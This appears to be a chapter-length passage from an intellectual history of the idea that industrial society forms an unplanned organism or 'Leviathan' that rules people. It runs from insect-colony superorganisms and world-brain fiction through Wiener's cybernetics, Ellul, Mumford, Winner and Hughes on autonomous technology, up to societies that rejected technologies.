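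People may obey the Leviathan only because they have not noticed what is happening. If so, its power is fragile, because anyone who worked it out could tell the others, and together they could weaken its hold, as BCG's consultants did with their email habit. If people would remain trapped even after learning the truth, something other than ignorance must be keeping them there.

The comparison with cells makes this gap easy to overlook. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, so a skin cell whose death benefits the body helps copies of its own genes survive. The body also destroys many of the cells that start to multiply abnormally. People who trade with one another are mostly not close relatives, and each has their own plans. Saying that the Leviathan envelops them like cells assumes the cooperation that needs explaining.

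A defender of Pawlowski could argue that competition and dependence supply the missing penalty. A city that worked less would lose customers to other suppliers, and after generations of importing food, few of its people would know how to farm. Most cities would then conform without anyone giving an order or seeing the whole pattern.

But this repair makes the organism less necessary to the explanation. If lost wages, rival suppliers and forgotten skills explain why people carry on, the idea that the Leviathan has needs must predict something more. It might predict, for example, that after a worldwide cut in working hours, production would return to its old level even though most people preferred the shorter hours and every competitor had taken part. Pawlowski's story makes such a claim, that the whole maintains itself to people's detriment, but because it is fiction it cannot provide evidence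 for it.

The loss of the "sovereignty of the world" can also mean that people lose it without anyone else gaining it. In law, a sovereign has the final decision, and an unconscious organism decides nothing, so strictly speaking the Leviathan cannot be sovereign. But if no government, electorate or alliance could any longer change the direction of world trade, nobody would be sovereign over it. This weaker claim doesn't require an organism with interests, and it is easier to test, because historians can check whether attempts to change direction succeeded. Moynihan favours the stronger reading, in which the Leviathan gains the sovereignty that people lose, since he describes it as a parasite and a dictator.

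### Readers and possible influence

SF Encyclopedia says that Pawlowski's future history anticipates Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930), and Black Coat Press notes that it came almost 20 years earlier. Neither claims that Stapledon had read it. Moynihan groups Pawlowski with Britton and other forgotten authors who had similar visions, but does not trace any of their work to him. The book therefore has no established influence on later versions of the Leviathan idea.

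Lack of access may be part of the reason. Readers without French had no evident way to read the novel before Stableford's translation. French readers had easier access. Author Wars' *Voyage au pays de la quatrième dimension* records that Denoël issued the novel as a paperback in 1962.

The art historian Jean Clair thought that the novel had inspired Marcel Duchamp's *Large Glass*, a construction of two glass panels that Duchamp began in 1915. Even if Clair was right, this does not show that Duchamp, or anyone else, took up the idea of the Leviathan. Admirers of the novel have often valued it for other things. The BnF record links Pawlowski to only one theme, the fourth dimension, and the passages that Stableford singled out for praise concern "atomic dissociation" and the biotechnologies of the Scientific Era.

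Letters could still provide evidence of influence. According to Author Wars, a 2002 French reprint edited by Eric Walbecq includes Pawlowski's correspondence from 1913 to 1924. Those years cover the novel's early reception and the publication of its second edition, but end before Britton's play and Stapledon's novel appeared in 1930.

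## Insect colonies, world brains and mass society, 1919–1946

Pawlowski compared people to the cells of a body but gave the cells no reason to cooperate. Entomologists of the same period could study real cooperation in colonies of ants and termites, where thousands of separate animals feed, defend and repair the colony, and most of them never breed. Between the world wars, writers and scientists compared what industrial society was becoming to these colonies and to the brain, but they disagreed about whether the change was welcome.

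### The colony as one organism

In *The Ant-Colony as an Organism*, a lecture he gave in August 1910, the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler argued that an ant colony is literally an organism. He defined an organism as a coordinated system of activities that obtains food, produces offspring and protects itself from disturbances, and an ant colony does all three. Its queen and the young males and females that will mate correspond to an animal's reproductive cells, and its sterile workers to the rest of the body, which feeds and shelters those cells.

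Wheeler's best evidence was that colonies repair themselves, and Butler and Pawlowski had described nothing similar. If someone removes all the workers from a young colony, a well-fed queen will raise a new brood to replace them. If someone removes the queen instead, a worker will often develop ovaries and begin to lay, although she cannot produce new workers or queens because she has not mated. In both cases the colony moves back towards its earlier state, so it is goal-directed.

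A colony that repairs itself can still end up serving another species. Wheeler described a beetle whose larvae eat the ants' young while the ants tend them affectionately. The ants respond to the loss by trying to turn their remaining queen larvae into workers, but they start too late and produce useless creatures halfway between queen and worker. A queen of another ant species can also enter a nest and replace its queen. The workers adopt her and raise her eggs, foraging and nursing as before, but the next generation belongs to her species. These cases are a counterpart in nature to the "planetary cuckoo", Moynihan's name for Pawlowski's Leviathan, and they show that workers need not notice a change in what their work is for. But these parasites, like real cuckoos, evolved by natural selection and did not form out of their hosts' cooperation.

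Wheeler also denied that anyone rules a colony. Aristotle had assumed that a king or leader directed it, as in the Greek states. Later naturalists changed "king" to "queen" when they discovered that she was female. Wheeler pointed out that the queen does little except lay eggs, and called the colony "a kind of communistic anarchy". He could not explain how the workers coordinate. The German biologist Hans Driesch had proposed that an immaterial agency, the "entelechy", controls living things, but Wheeler found this idea useless for understanding ants.

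Eugène Marais, a South African lawyer and journalist who studied termites for ten years, gave the queen a much larger role in *The Soul of the White Ant*. He described a termite nest as a single animal whose organs have not yet fused. In his view, an individual termite has no free will, and an invisible influence from the queen determines everything it does. He claimed that this influence passes through thin steel plates, weakens with distance and stops when she dies.

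Later biology favours Wheeler on this point. Matthews (2023), in *Hive and Distributed Mind*, quotes the ant specialists Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson, who wrote that a colony has "no overseer or 'brain caste'" and organises itself through the separate responses of its members. Marais was not wholly wrong, since queens do influence breeding among other members of the colony, but they do not control every movement. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Insect Societies*, a chemical signal from the mother probably helped to delay her daughters' fertility in the early evolution of ants.

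Wheeler called the idea that an insect colony is one animal "somewhat thread-bare" in 1910, 15 years before Marais published his main article on termites, though Moynihan counts Marais among the first to see the colony this way. According to a biographical note in the English edition of Marais's book, a famous European author published half of Marais's life's work as his own in 1926. If that is true, some of the resemblance between books on insect societies came from copying.

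### What the workers lost

A superorganism is a colony or society whose members depend on one another so closely that the whole behaves like one organism. The word began as a term for human society, and Boomsma and Gawne (2018), in *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, trace it to Herbert Spencer in 1885. According to Moynihan, Wheeler first used it in 1919, in a comic speech where he pretended to read out letters from a termite king. Wheeler's 1922 public lectures on social insects in Boston ran in a magazine and then appeared as a book, *Social life among the insects* (1923). In 1927 he published *Emergent evolution and the social*, whose title links the study of societies to the philosophical idea of emergence.

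In Moynihan's account, Wheeler noted that worker ants, in adapting to colony life, have lost not only their wings and fertility but all the organs of "independent viability" that their solitary ancestors had. Their brains have shrunk and their sense organs have withered. Wheeler and others feared that humanity might be going the same way.

These losses explain how a colony can hold its members without a penalty, which Pawlowski's story also lacked. A worker ant that left the nest for good could not survive long or found a colony of her own.

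William Patten, a professor of biology at Dartmouth College, applied the picture to industry in *The grand strategy of evolution* (1920), subtitled "the social philosophy of a biologist". Urban (1921), who reviewed the book for Dartmouth's alumni magazine, thought that most people would now have to return to philosophy through the special sciences. That belief helps to explain why a biologist's opinions on world trade found an audience.

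Moynihan recounts that Patten rapturously announced the birth of a "giant organism" from the growing traffic between continents. Patten called it an "infant monster" whose organs included everything from rainforests to refineries. He described it as feeding on iron, sunlight and soil and spreading its industrial limbs over land, sea and air, and he asked when it would become aware of itself.

Feeding and growth are weak evidence of an organism, since a forest fire also consumes fuel and spreads. Wheeler had stronger evidence, because his colonies replaced lost parts. High freight rates are enough to explain why shipowners rebuilt their fleets after the First World War, though this may look like an economy replacing its own lost parts.

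### World brains in fiction

On a Sunday in April 1930, actors in London performed *Brain: A Play of the Whole Earth* by Lionel Britton, a self-educated socialist who had started factory work at 13. In the play, which Moynihan rescued from obscurity, all of humanity builds a mechanical brain in the Sahara. The brain outgrows the desert and comes to do all the world's thinking and control everything people do. They slowly lose their autonomy until they work in unison, like neurons.

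The play revolted most critics. One called it "totally unconvincing", and another complained that Britton had come to his own premiere without evening dress. But Britton was describing a future he wanted. At the end, the Brain drifts through space towards a collision with a wandering star, and spends its last moments regretting that people did not collectivise sooner. The ending also suggests an argument against Britton's view, since a world with only one brain has no backup if that brain fails. Moynihan similarly suggests that many small errors may be easier to bear than the folly of a single world brain.

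Britton's Brain coordinates people, has aims and subordinates them, but unlike the Leviathan it is built deliberately, so it largely fails the condition of being unintended. It is closer to Hobbes's artificial man, although Hobbes's subjects wanted protection, while the people in Britton's Brain give up their separate lives.

The English novelist Olaf Stapledon imagined superhuman minds with both hope and fear. His *Last and First Men* (1930), which contains the first known use of "group mind" in science fiction, follows a series of human species over two billion years. One species creates giant brains, which enslave it. The last species, on Neptune, can join telepathically in a single mind and then return to individual life. In *Star Maker* (1937), whole worlds join in this way. These group minds are conscious and their members share in the experience, so Stapledon could present the union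 as a gain for them. The union depends entirely on telepathy, however, and neither novel shows how trade or machinery could produce it.

The German novelist Paul Gurk wrote *Tuzub 37* in Berlin in the 1930s as a protest against Hitlerism. Moynihan describes its distant future, in which a "grey humanity" has merged into one uniform, centralised mass. People act without thinking, as cells of a vast machine that replaces flesh with metal. The machine treats unevenness as ugly, so it levels the mountains and fills in the oceans. The last remains of living nature go into museums, which it later destroys. Its final goal is the "procreation of machines by machines", which Butler had proposed 60 years earlier in a much lighter tone.

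The Soviet physicist Boris Weinberg had already imagined a similar levelling in 1927, and approved of it. In his fantasy, which Moynihan also discusses, he looks back from the year 23,000 on an "Earth Improvement Committee" that sets up a department for abolishing the oceans and drains them over some 8,000 years. The levelled planet then supports 280 billion people, who have merged their nations and languages and no longer fight wars. Wild animals survive in 80 nature reserves.

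Weinberg and Gurk both imagine a flattened Earth, but Weinberg's people gain farmland and peace from it, whereas Gurk's grey humanity works towards a world that doesn't need people. The politics of the two countries probably mattered too. Gurk was living under a dictatorship that demanded uniformity. Britton admired the Soviet Union until he visited it in 1935 and came home disillusioned.

Pawlowski's story is closer to the idea of an unplanned ruler than any of these stories. Weinberg's committee and Britton's builders know what they are making. Gurk's mass obeys without thinking, but it is centralised and regimented, much like the regime he was attacking. Patten's giant organism, which he welcomed, is the nearest match among these because it grew out of commerce without a plan.

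### A planetary mind as destiny

Other writers of the period presented a planetary mind as a forecast. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky began from an 1889 eyewitness report in *Nature* of a locust swarm over the Red Sea large enough to block the sun. Moynihan recounts that Vernadsky came to see the swarm as something like a moving rock formation with its own energy. Vernadsky later showed how much of the Earth's matter living things have produced. During the First World War, he became convinced that human thought would reorganise life on Earth as thoroughly as life had reorganised the rocks. He called the resulting layer the "noosphere", a planetary shell of thought, and pointed to artificial chemicals and new, man-made species as signs of it.

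Vernadsky's evidence supports a claim about the size of humanity's effects, but it does not show that humanity is acting as one mind. A system can change the whole planet without meeting the condition of being goal-directed. Locusts can strip a province without a common plan, and factories can poison a shared river even if every owner would prefer clean water.

In the 1920s, Vernadsky asked whether atomic energy might lead to humanity's "self-destruction", but by 1943 he had put the fear aside. He argued that the noosphere had deep roots in the history of life and that the accidents of human history could not prevent it. But past survival does not guarantee future survival. Anyone who can look back over the history of life belongs to a line that has not yet died out, so the past will seem to lead to the present.

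Vernadsky worked out these ideas in conversation with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist. Teilhard believed that all evolution tends towards one unification in which the divine spirit will show itself, and that not even a planetary catastrophe could stop it. Vernadsky's version was more materialistic, but both men believed the outcome was settled. That belief leaves little reason to ask who would control a planetary mind or how people could correct it.

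The American philosopher Oliver Reiser was more anxious. In *World Sensorium*, published in 1946 after the atomic bombing of Japan, he argued that humanity could survive only by replacing nationalism with a "world-brain". He compared civilisation to a jellyfish, whose nerves have no centre, and said it still "must get a head". He thought this was already happening, with radio and radar serving as nerves and individual people becoming brain cells. He saw humanity as a whole as the head of a giant embryo that would give the planet a soul.

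Reiser's metaphor is at odds with his purpose, because an embryo grows a head without anyone choosing that it should, while Reiser was campaigning for a world government that people might decide not to create. He insisted that his world state would be democratic, but reviewers suspected another plan for "world dictatorship". Albert Einstein wrote to him in 1948 that their outlooks were "very near", but did not want to say so in public.

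Moynihan told RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, that as many thinkers had welcomed a global brain as had called it a catastrophe. He added that individuals will necessarily lose some autonomy if global coordination intensifies. Whether they do depends on what is coordinated. For example, an international treaty has set common rules for sending letters between countries since the 1870s without dictating what people write in them.

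### Russell's objection

The philosopher Bertrand Russell admired Britton but distrusted his wish for a civilisation with a single centre. As Moynihan reports, Russell pointed out that the brain governs the body "not democratically but autocratically". He asked whether we have any reason to think that hair and nails like being cut, and added that nobody respects an inflamed appendix's "right of self-determination". Anyone who recommends the body as a model for society is therefore recommending tyranny, knowingly or not.

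T. H. Huxley had made the same observation about the brain in 1871 to argue for strong government, whereas Russell treated it as a reason to drop the comparison. Russell's objection would hardly have troubled Britton, who wanted individuality to disappear. It is more damaging to Reiser, because he wanted both a head for the world and a democracy but did not explain how citizens acting as brain cells could vote the head out of office.

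This objection does not apply to the insect colony, which on Wheeler's account has no ruling brain. But the colony is a poor model of freedom, because its workers have no life outside the nest. Neither comparison settles how people should live, as Moynihan also concludes.

Russell's argument, like Spencer's moral objection to subordination, does not show that what he rejected could never happen. People who feared a world brain still needed to know whether human societies develop as insect colonies did.

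### Why human workers are not worker ants

Milton F. Crowell, who compared insect and human societies, asked whether the two might eventually evolve into the same type. Ants show that a society can maintain and repair itself without a ruler or any member who understands it, and that its members can become unable to live any other way. But the reasons this happened to ants mostly do not apply to people.

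The biggest difference is who breeds. In a typical colony with one queen, the workers are her daughters. A sterile worker has no descendants, but the brothers and sisters she raises carry many of the same genes, and some of them will found new colonies. Natural selection can therefore favour workers who give up everything for the nest. A coal miner who ruins his lungs to heat the homes of strangers does not help his own genes spread by doing so, and he may well have children to provide for.

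Boomsma and Gawne argue that colonies could become superorganisms only where the parents were strictly monogamous, which made the offspring as closely related as possible. They reserve the word for species with physically distinct castes, including workers that can never mate, and regard the change to a superorganism as irreversible. By this standard no human society is a superorganism, however much its members depend on one another. Wheeler had noticed part of the difference in 1910. He called both insect colonies and human societies organisms, but he classed the colony as a family and human society as an association of many families.

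Competition between colonies also shaped the ants. Principia Cybernetica Web describes an early stage at which some daughters delayed breeding and helped their mother instead. Eventually only nests with such helpers survived, and selection began to act on whole colonies. Patten's giant organism and Reiser's world brain, like the Leviathan, would have had no others of their kind to compete with.

Moynihan mentions evidence that human brains have become smaller, and wonders whether people are becoming more like the naked mole rat, a rodent that lives in colonies and has a very small brain for its size. But smaller brains could have other causes, such as smaller bodies, and humans have not divided into a few breeders and many permanent helpers.

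Some less specialised ants make a better comparison with people. In an excerpt from *The Superorganism* published by VPM (2008), Hölldobler and Wilson describe species in which every colony member can reproduce and nestmates compete to do so. These colonies still divide their labour and communicate closely, but their members keep interests of their own.

Even the more advanced colonies are less harmonious than Britton's generation supposed. The termite specialist Alfred Emerson developed the superorganism idea "to its extreme degree", according to a National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024). Boomsma and Gawne cite him as an example of how the idea lost its link to physical castes and came to suggest a vague harmony at every level of life. Wenseleers (2009) writes in *The Superorganism Revisited* that the concept largely fell into disrepute in the 1970s and 1980s, after biologists discovered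 that workers often manipulate breeding in their own favour, harming the colony.

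## Cybernetics and the argument over autonomous technology, 1948–1984

William Morton Wheeler could show that an ant colony repairs itself, but not how the ants coordinate the repair. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) described a kind of self-correction that animals and machines share, and argued that societies depend on it too. His account let people ask more precisely what it would take for a society to have a goal. Over the next 30 years, several critics of technology argued that industrial society had slipped out of human control. Sociologists and historians replied that people had shaped its machines at every stage.

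### How a thermostat keeps to its goal

Wiener defined feedback as controlling a machine according to its actual performance rather than its expected performance. The door to a lift shaft, for example, should unlock only when the lift has arrived. If it unlocked whenever someone called the lift, a passenger might step into an empty shaft.

In his technical book *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener gave the household thermostat as an example of correcting feedback. He called this kind of feedback negative because it opposes what the system is already doing. When someone opens a window, the furnace runs longer and the temperature hardly changes.

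A little algebra shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose an operator orders an output X, and the machinery multiplies any signal it receives by A. If the machinery acts only on the difference between the order and its own output O, then O = A × (X − O), so O = X × A/(1 + A). If A is 99, the machine delivers 99% of the order. If frozen grease halves A, it still delivers 98%, whereas a machine without feedback would lose half its output.

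Late feedback can make an error grow. Wiener showed that if a correction comes after a fixed delay and is larger than the error that prompted it, the system overshoots by more each time. He compared this with patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. They reach for a cigarette, swing past it, then overshoot again on the way back. A government that fights a slump using two-year-old figures may make the next boom worse for a similar reason.

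A thermostat has a goal because it has a thermometer, a furnace and a dial that someone set. Adam Smith's market for bread has rough equivalents, since bakers see the price and change how much they bake. It is much less clear what the dial would be for a whole industrial society, or what would bring the society back to its setting.

### Machines made of people

Wiener thought that an organisation could be a machine even if all its parts were people. It matters little that they are flesh and blood, he wrote, when the organisation uses them as "cogs and levers and rods" rather than as responsible human beings. He had in mind government offices, armies, vast laboratories and corporations, and he feared that they would follow instructions too literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", as Wiener retold it, a father wishes for a hundred pounds and receives it as compensation for his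 son's death at the factory. A corporation whose managers ask only for higher profits may similarly deliver them by causing harm that the managers never intended.

The comparison holds only while people behave like parts of a machine, but people can stop behaving that way. Wiener, for example, openly refused to do any more military work after the war.

His theory also implies that the most machine-like organisations are bad at keeping to a goal. Steve Heims, who introduced a reprint of the book, quotes Wiener's protest in the 1950 edition against organisations in which all orders come from above and none return. Such an organisation has no feedback. Its members resemble the dancing figures on a music box, which Wiener called blind, deaf and dumb because they follow a fixed pattern and cannot respond to anything outside it. An organisation that listened to its members would keep to its goal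 better, whether or not the goal was good for them.

### Dubarle's governing machine

On 28 December 1948, the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* and imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing. It would collect information on things such as production and markets, allow for average human psychology, and work out what was likely to happen and the best decision. Dubarle drew on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every game and could, without violence, leave everyone else to choose between near-immediate ruin and cooperation with its plan.

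Dubarle did not expect the machine soon, because people react to events and so change the rules of the game while they are playing it. He pointed to the Gallup poll, which had just failed to predict Harry Truman's election. In his view, prediction could be stable only if most people were unaware enough for better-informed players to exploit them, or if they willingly handed their decisions to a privileged few. He thought the century was wavering between endless turbulence and a "prodigious Leviathan" that would make Hobbes's look like a pleasant joke.

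Wiener quoted the review at length but saw a different danger. He thought the machine far too crude to take control of humanity by itself, but a group of people might use it to control the rest. Leaders could also control people without the machine, through political techniques just as indifferent to human possibilities. He believed something like this was already happening on both sides of the Cold War.

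Dubarle's Leviathan is closer to Hobbes's than to Pawlowski's, because people would build it to govern. But Dubarle's point about stability applies to unplanned systems too, including Pawlowski's Leviathan, which also seemed to depend on people not noticing it.

*Règne machinal* (2021), by the French anti-technology group Pièces et main d'œuvre, reprints Dubarle's article as the first of three points in a progression towards enslavement. The second is a 1980 article by Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of France's school for senior civil servants. He reported that France had 120,000 computerised filing systems and was adding another 120,000 every year, and that the average French person was on file 200 times. The third point is 2021, when people in France had to show a code to enter many public places during the Covid-19 pandemic. Three points picked in hindsight are weak evidence of a trend, and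 the French government suspended the code requirement in March 2022. Kalfon put the responsibility on people, who decide what to ask the machines and may then hide behind the answers.

### Ellul's technique and Mumford's megamachine

Jacques Ellul, a professor of history and sociology at Bordeaux, did not share Wiener and Dubarle's assumption that somebody would be in control. According to Crabtree (2022), he wrote *The Technological Society* between 1952 and 1954, and an English translation followed in 1964. P2P Foundation's *Technological Society* quotes his definition of "technique" as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity, at a given stage of development. Machines are only one kind of technique; others include production schedules, advertising campaigns and training plans for runners.

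Ellul argued that the most efficient method selects itself. Suppose a post office tests two ways of sorting letters and finds that one handles 20% more an hour. The manager could keep the slower method, but would have to defend it to superiors who have seen the same figures, and the next manager would face the same problem. On Ellul's account, the manager makes no real choice and only records the result.

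He also argued that each technique creates problems that only further techniques can solve. In the English cotton industry, John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster than spinners could supply them with yarn. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny of the 1760s helped relieve the shortage. Later spinning machines produced so much yarn that weavers could not keep up, and Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785. Elwell (2026), in *Technique and Control*, summarises the general claim that nobody can change one technology without affecting many other objects and methods, and that the resulting combinations keep themselves going.

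Some history supports Ellul. Before the Russian Revolution, Lenin attacked Frederick Taylor's system of timing factory work as a way of enslaving workers, but in 1918 he told Soviet industry to try it. If enemies of capitalism adopt its factory methods, politics may shape those methods less than people suppose.

Someone has to decide which results and drawbacks to count before any method can be called the "most efficient". A faster way of sorting letters may produce more mistakes or injure more wrists. A post office that measured errors might choose a different method, and a government that wanted to create jobs might choose a slower one. Ellul's followers can reply that officials prefer whatever is easy to count, such as letters per hour. That is plausible, but it is a claim about officials, and a different government could change what they have to report.

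Efficiency is also a strange goal for a system, because it is a ratio of results to resources used and doesn't specify what to produce. Two societies could both become more efficient every year while one built hospitals and the other built missiles. Ellul's theory may explain why similar methods spread, but it doesn't identify an outcome to which society returns after a disturbance.

Whether technique subordinates people depends partly on what they want. Zimmerman (2026), the founder of an AI company writing in the magazine *Palladium*, recalls that Ellul compared modern people to Esau, who sold his birthright for a meal. Ellul thought that curing disease with antibiotics or producing more steel hardly mattered, because truth and freedom were higher goals. A parent whose child survived pneumonia because of antibiotics may disagree. People who knowingly accept less freedom for such benefits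 have made a bargain, but later generations may no longer be able to refuse it.

The American historian Lewis Mumford gave the name "megamachine" to a social order that uses people as interchangeable parts. He thought that the kings of ancient Egypt had assembled the first one to build the pyramids. They had only simple tools, so the machine consisted of labourers, overseers and scribes whose tasks fitted together. Like Wiener, Mumford thought that a machine could be made of people.

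Mumford's megamachine, unlike Ellul's technique, has rulers. A pharaoh wanted a tomb, and Mumford believed modern military and scientific elites had ambitions of their own. His theory can therefore explain who benefits and why they defend the arrangement, which Pawlowski's story left out. But the megamachine is a poor example of an unplanned ruler, because people at the top intend much of what it does. Mumford's remedy was something like a religious conversion, after which people would again value human personality above machines. He had less to offer people who already disliked the system but would lose their living if they left it.

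### Winner's technological drift

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, was at the University of California, Berkeley, in December 1964 when a student speaker told a crowd to put their bodies on the gears of the machine and make it stop. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) credits the speech with introducing him to his subject. The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* recounts that he asked "What governs?" instead of political theorists' usual question, who governs. He wanted to know whether an advanced technological society has requirements that prevail regardless of who holds power.

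Winner rejected the idea that technology follows a fixed law to an inevitable end. He preferred to speak of "technological drift", in which people develop many technologies, each for a narrow purpose, and these interact in ways that nobody foresees. The shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis decided to build supertankers, and engineers decided how to design them. But when a badly built tanker breaks up and covers a beach in oil, Winner thought it odd to say that "we" chose the ship, the company, the laws it sailed under and the wreck, since most people cannot remember being asked.

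Winner's best example comes from Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Lapps, now usually called the Skolt Sámi, who herded reindeer in northern Finland. In the 1960s, a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the Sevettijärvi region for fishing trips. Herders soon saw that they could use snowmobiles to round up their reindeer in a single operation, so they stopped staying close to the animals through the winter. The reindeer became wild again, and only organised groups of herders on snowmobiles could catch them. The herds shrank, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Families also had to find cash for machines, fuel and repairs. Many sold their animals and gave up herding, and a community that had been highly egalitarian soon had clear winners and losers.

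The Skolts knew what they were doing when they bought snowmobiles, but few of them can have wanted all the results. A herder could do without a snowmobile while the reindeer were tame, but skis and sleds became much less useful once other people's snowmobiles had helped to make the animals wild. Winner distinguishes choosing, as the first herders did, from adapting to conditions that someone else's choice has created, as many later herders did.

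This evidence comes from one small community, and Pelto himself thought that neither technology nor culture alone could explain the changes. Differences in the herders' skill, health and attitude affected who prospered. But the case shows better than Ellul's general argument how a free decision by some people can leave others with little choice.

Winner also explained why democratic politics may respond too late. In the usual American theory, people who share an interest form a group and press the government to protect it. They can do this only if they know their interest is at risk. People downstream from a factory may not know about a pollutant until it has harmed them, when they can do little but ask for compensation. Winner called this "barndoor closure". Some scholars proposed that governments assess new technologies in advance and encourage opposition to them. Winner doubted that more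 data would be enough, because people also lacked a clear idea of what it meant to choose or control a technology.

Winner pointed out that unforeseen consequences are not unique to modern machines. The Athenian lawgiver Solon had warned that nobody can tell how an action will end. This strengthens the case for drift but makes it less informative about technology, since a war, a new religion or a tax can also have unforeseen results. Innovation may well have made such surprises faster and larger, as Winner suggested, but that has to be shown case by case.

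Drift also lacks a goal, so people can lose control of a technology without being governed by it. The Skolt herders' lives changed because several processes interfered with one another, and nothing in the account was steering towards fewer reindeer.

### When means choose the ends

Winner's second idea, "reverse adaptation", comes closer to describing a system with a goal. Mars Hill Audio quotes his explanation that people adjust their ends to match the character of the technical means available. They start with a tool and look for purposes that will keep it in use, whereas normally they would start with a purpose and look for a tool. Wiener knew of a comic case, an American engineer who bought an expensive player piano but cared about its mechanism rather than its music.

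An electricity company can do the same on a much larger scale. Suppose it owns a power station that can supply 1,000 megawatts, and pays $100 million a year in interest and upkeep however much it generates. Customers use all 1,000 megawatts on winter evenings but only 500 on average over the year. Each megawatt-hour sold must cover about $23 of the fixed cost. If the company can raise average use to 700 megawatts without raising the evening peak, the figure falls to about $16. It therefore offers cheap electricity at night and advertises electric water heaters.

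Some of the new customers also buy electric cookers, which they use in the evening. Peak demand rises, and the company needs another power station. Since large stations cost less per megawatt than small ones, it builds one bigger than it needs for now. It then has spare capacity again, which gives it another reason to create demand by advertising.

Real companies behaved in much this way. In Chicago around 1900, Samuel Insull looked for customers, such as street railways, who would use his generators at different times of day from households. In 1956, American manufacturers and electricity companies launched a campaign called "Live Better Electrically". Electricity use in the United States doubled about every ten years until the early 1970s, and planners came to treat future growth at that rate as certain. Once they had built for that growth, they had a strong reason to make it happen. Technology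 and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes two historians on the general point that, even if technology does not drive history, influential people's belief that it does has real consequences.

A sceptic can explain all this by profit. Insull wanted money, and his customers wanted light, transport and lower prices. Both got what they wanted, so it isn't obvious that anyone was serving the power stations. Reverse adaptation adds to this explanation only where the pressure to use the equipment outlasts the equipment's original purpose, or overrides what customers would have chosen without the persuasion.

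The 1970s provided a partial test. After the oil crisis of 1973, fuel prices rose and Americans used less electricity than planners had predicted. Companies had ordered power stations for demand that never came, and they cancelled many of them, including dozens of nuclear reactors. Advertising and cheap rates did not bring back the old rate of growth. In the early 1980s, California's regulators changed a pricing rule that had been one reason electricity companies pursued growth. They separated the companies' revenue from the amount of electricity sold, so that the companies no longer lost money when customers saved power.

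### What the bicycle could have been

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines how society changes. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) distinguishes this strong form from a weaker one, which admits that society influences technology but gives technology more weight. He also accuses some recent accounts of AI risk of technological determinism. He cites Winner when describing the general view, but Ellul fits the description better, since Winner doubted that "determinism" was the right word for what he saw.

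The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker attacked determinism by looking at technologies before they had settled into a final form. Their main example in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984) was the bicycle. In the 1870s, the leading design had a huge front wheel with the rider sitting above it. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and riding it took nerve. Many women and older men saw a machine that could throw them over the handlebars, and women in long skirts could hardly ride it at all. Pinch and Bijker argued that these groups judged the bicycle by different standards, so the danger that made it work for the young men made it fail for the others.

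The air-filled tyre had a similar history. Its makers offered it as a cure for vibration, which racing cyclists did not consider a problem, and many people thought it looked ridiculous. When cyclists using it began to win races, racers came to see it as a way to go faster and dropped their objections. By the late 1890s, the low "safety" bicycle with two wheels of similar size and air-filled tyres had become the standard design, and it looks inevitable now because the alternatives have gone.

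This explains something Ellul could not, because efficiency alone could not determine which bicycle was chosen while people disagreed about what a bicycle was for. But opinion did not settle everything, since the tyre made bicycles faster whatever anyone had thought of it beforehand. The history of how people agreed on a design also explains little about how the design affected them afterwards. A study of why engineers built the snowmobile as they did would not explain what happened at Sevettijärvi, where the herders had no part in designing it.

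Winner had already made a related objection in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). He accepted that studying the social origins of technology was needed to correct naive determinism, but argued that, taken literally, this approach implies that "technical things do not matter at all". Anyone who had found the powerful people behind an invention would think they had fully explained it.

### Hughes's momentum

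The American historian Thomas Hughes took a middle position. In *Networks of Power* (1983), he compared the early electricity systems of Chicago, Berlin and London. Engineers in all three cities could use much the same equipment. Samuel Insull built large central stations and gained a near monopoly in Chicago, while in Berlin a private company worked closely with the city government. In London, local authorities protected their independence, and dozens of small suppliers survived with incompatible equipment. The differences came largely from politics and law, which is hard to reconcile with strong technological determinism.

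Hughes argued that a large system later gains "momentum". Companies borrow money to build it, engineers train to run it, and towns and factories grow up around it. All of them then have reasons to keep it going in the same direction. People can shape a young system more easily than an old one, which has more influence on them. Both sides in the dispute can therefore be right about different periods. Pinch and Bijker studied the bicycle while its design was still open, whereas Ellul and Winner mostly described systems on which people already relied.

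In an earlier study, Hughes had described how momentum could carry engineers into politics. Before the First World War, chemists at the German company BASF learned to make ammonia under very high pressure. After the war, they applied the same skills to making methanol and then petrol from coal. By the early 1930s, IG Farben, which BASF had joined, had spent heavily on a petrol process that could not compete with cheap imported oil. In December 1933, the firm signed an agreement in which Hitler's government guaranteed a price for the petrol. This is a clearer case of reverse adaptation than the electricity company, because the engineers' skill and plant came first and the firm had to find a use for them. The directors were still responsible for the agreement.

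Momentum can explain why a system is hard to change without assuming that the system has a goal, but it does not explain how a system could return to its old course after being changed. Wiener's thermostat brings a room back to a set temperature, whereas a heavy lorry that has turned does not steer itself back to its old route. American electricity demand after 1973 behaved more like the lorry. Momentum is also easy to invoke after the event, since any survival can be put down to enough of it and any collapse to too little. To use it as more than a description, a historian would have to estimate in advance how much money, training and equipment depended on the system and how much force it would take to change it.

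### Technologies that people refused

Societies can reject a technology even when it is ready to use, so the most efficient method is not always adopted automatically. By 1978 Austria had finished its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, and the government held a referendum on whether to start it. A majority of 50.5% voted against, and the plant has never operated. In the United States, Congress had stopped funding a supersonic airliner in 1971, although Britain and France went ahead with Concorde.

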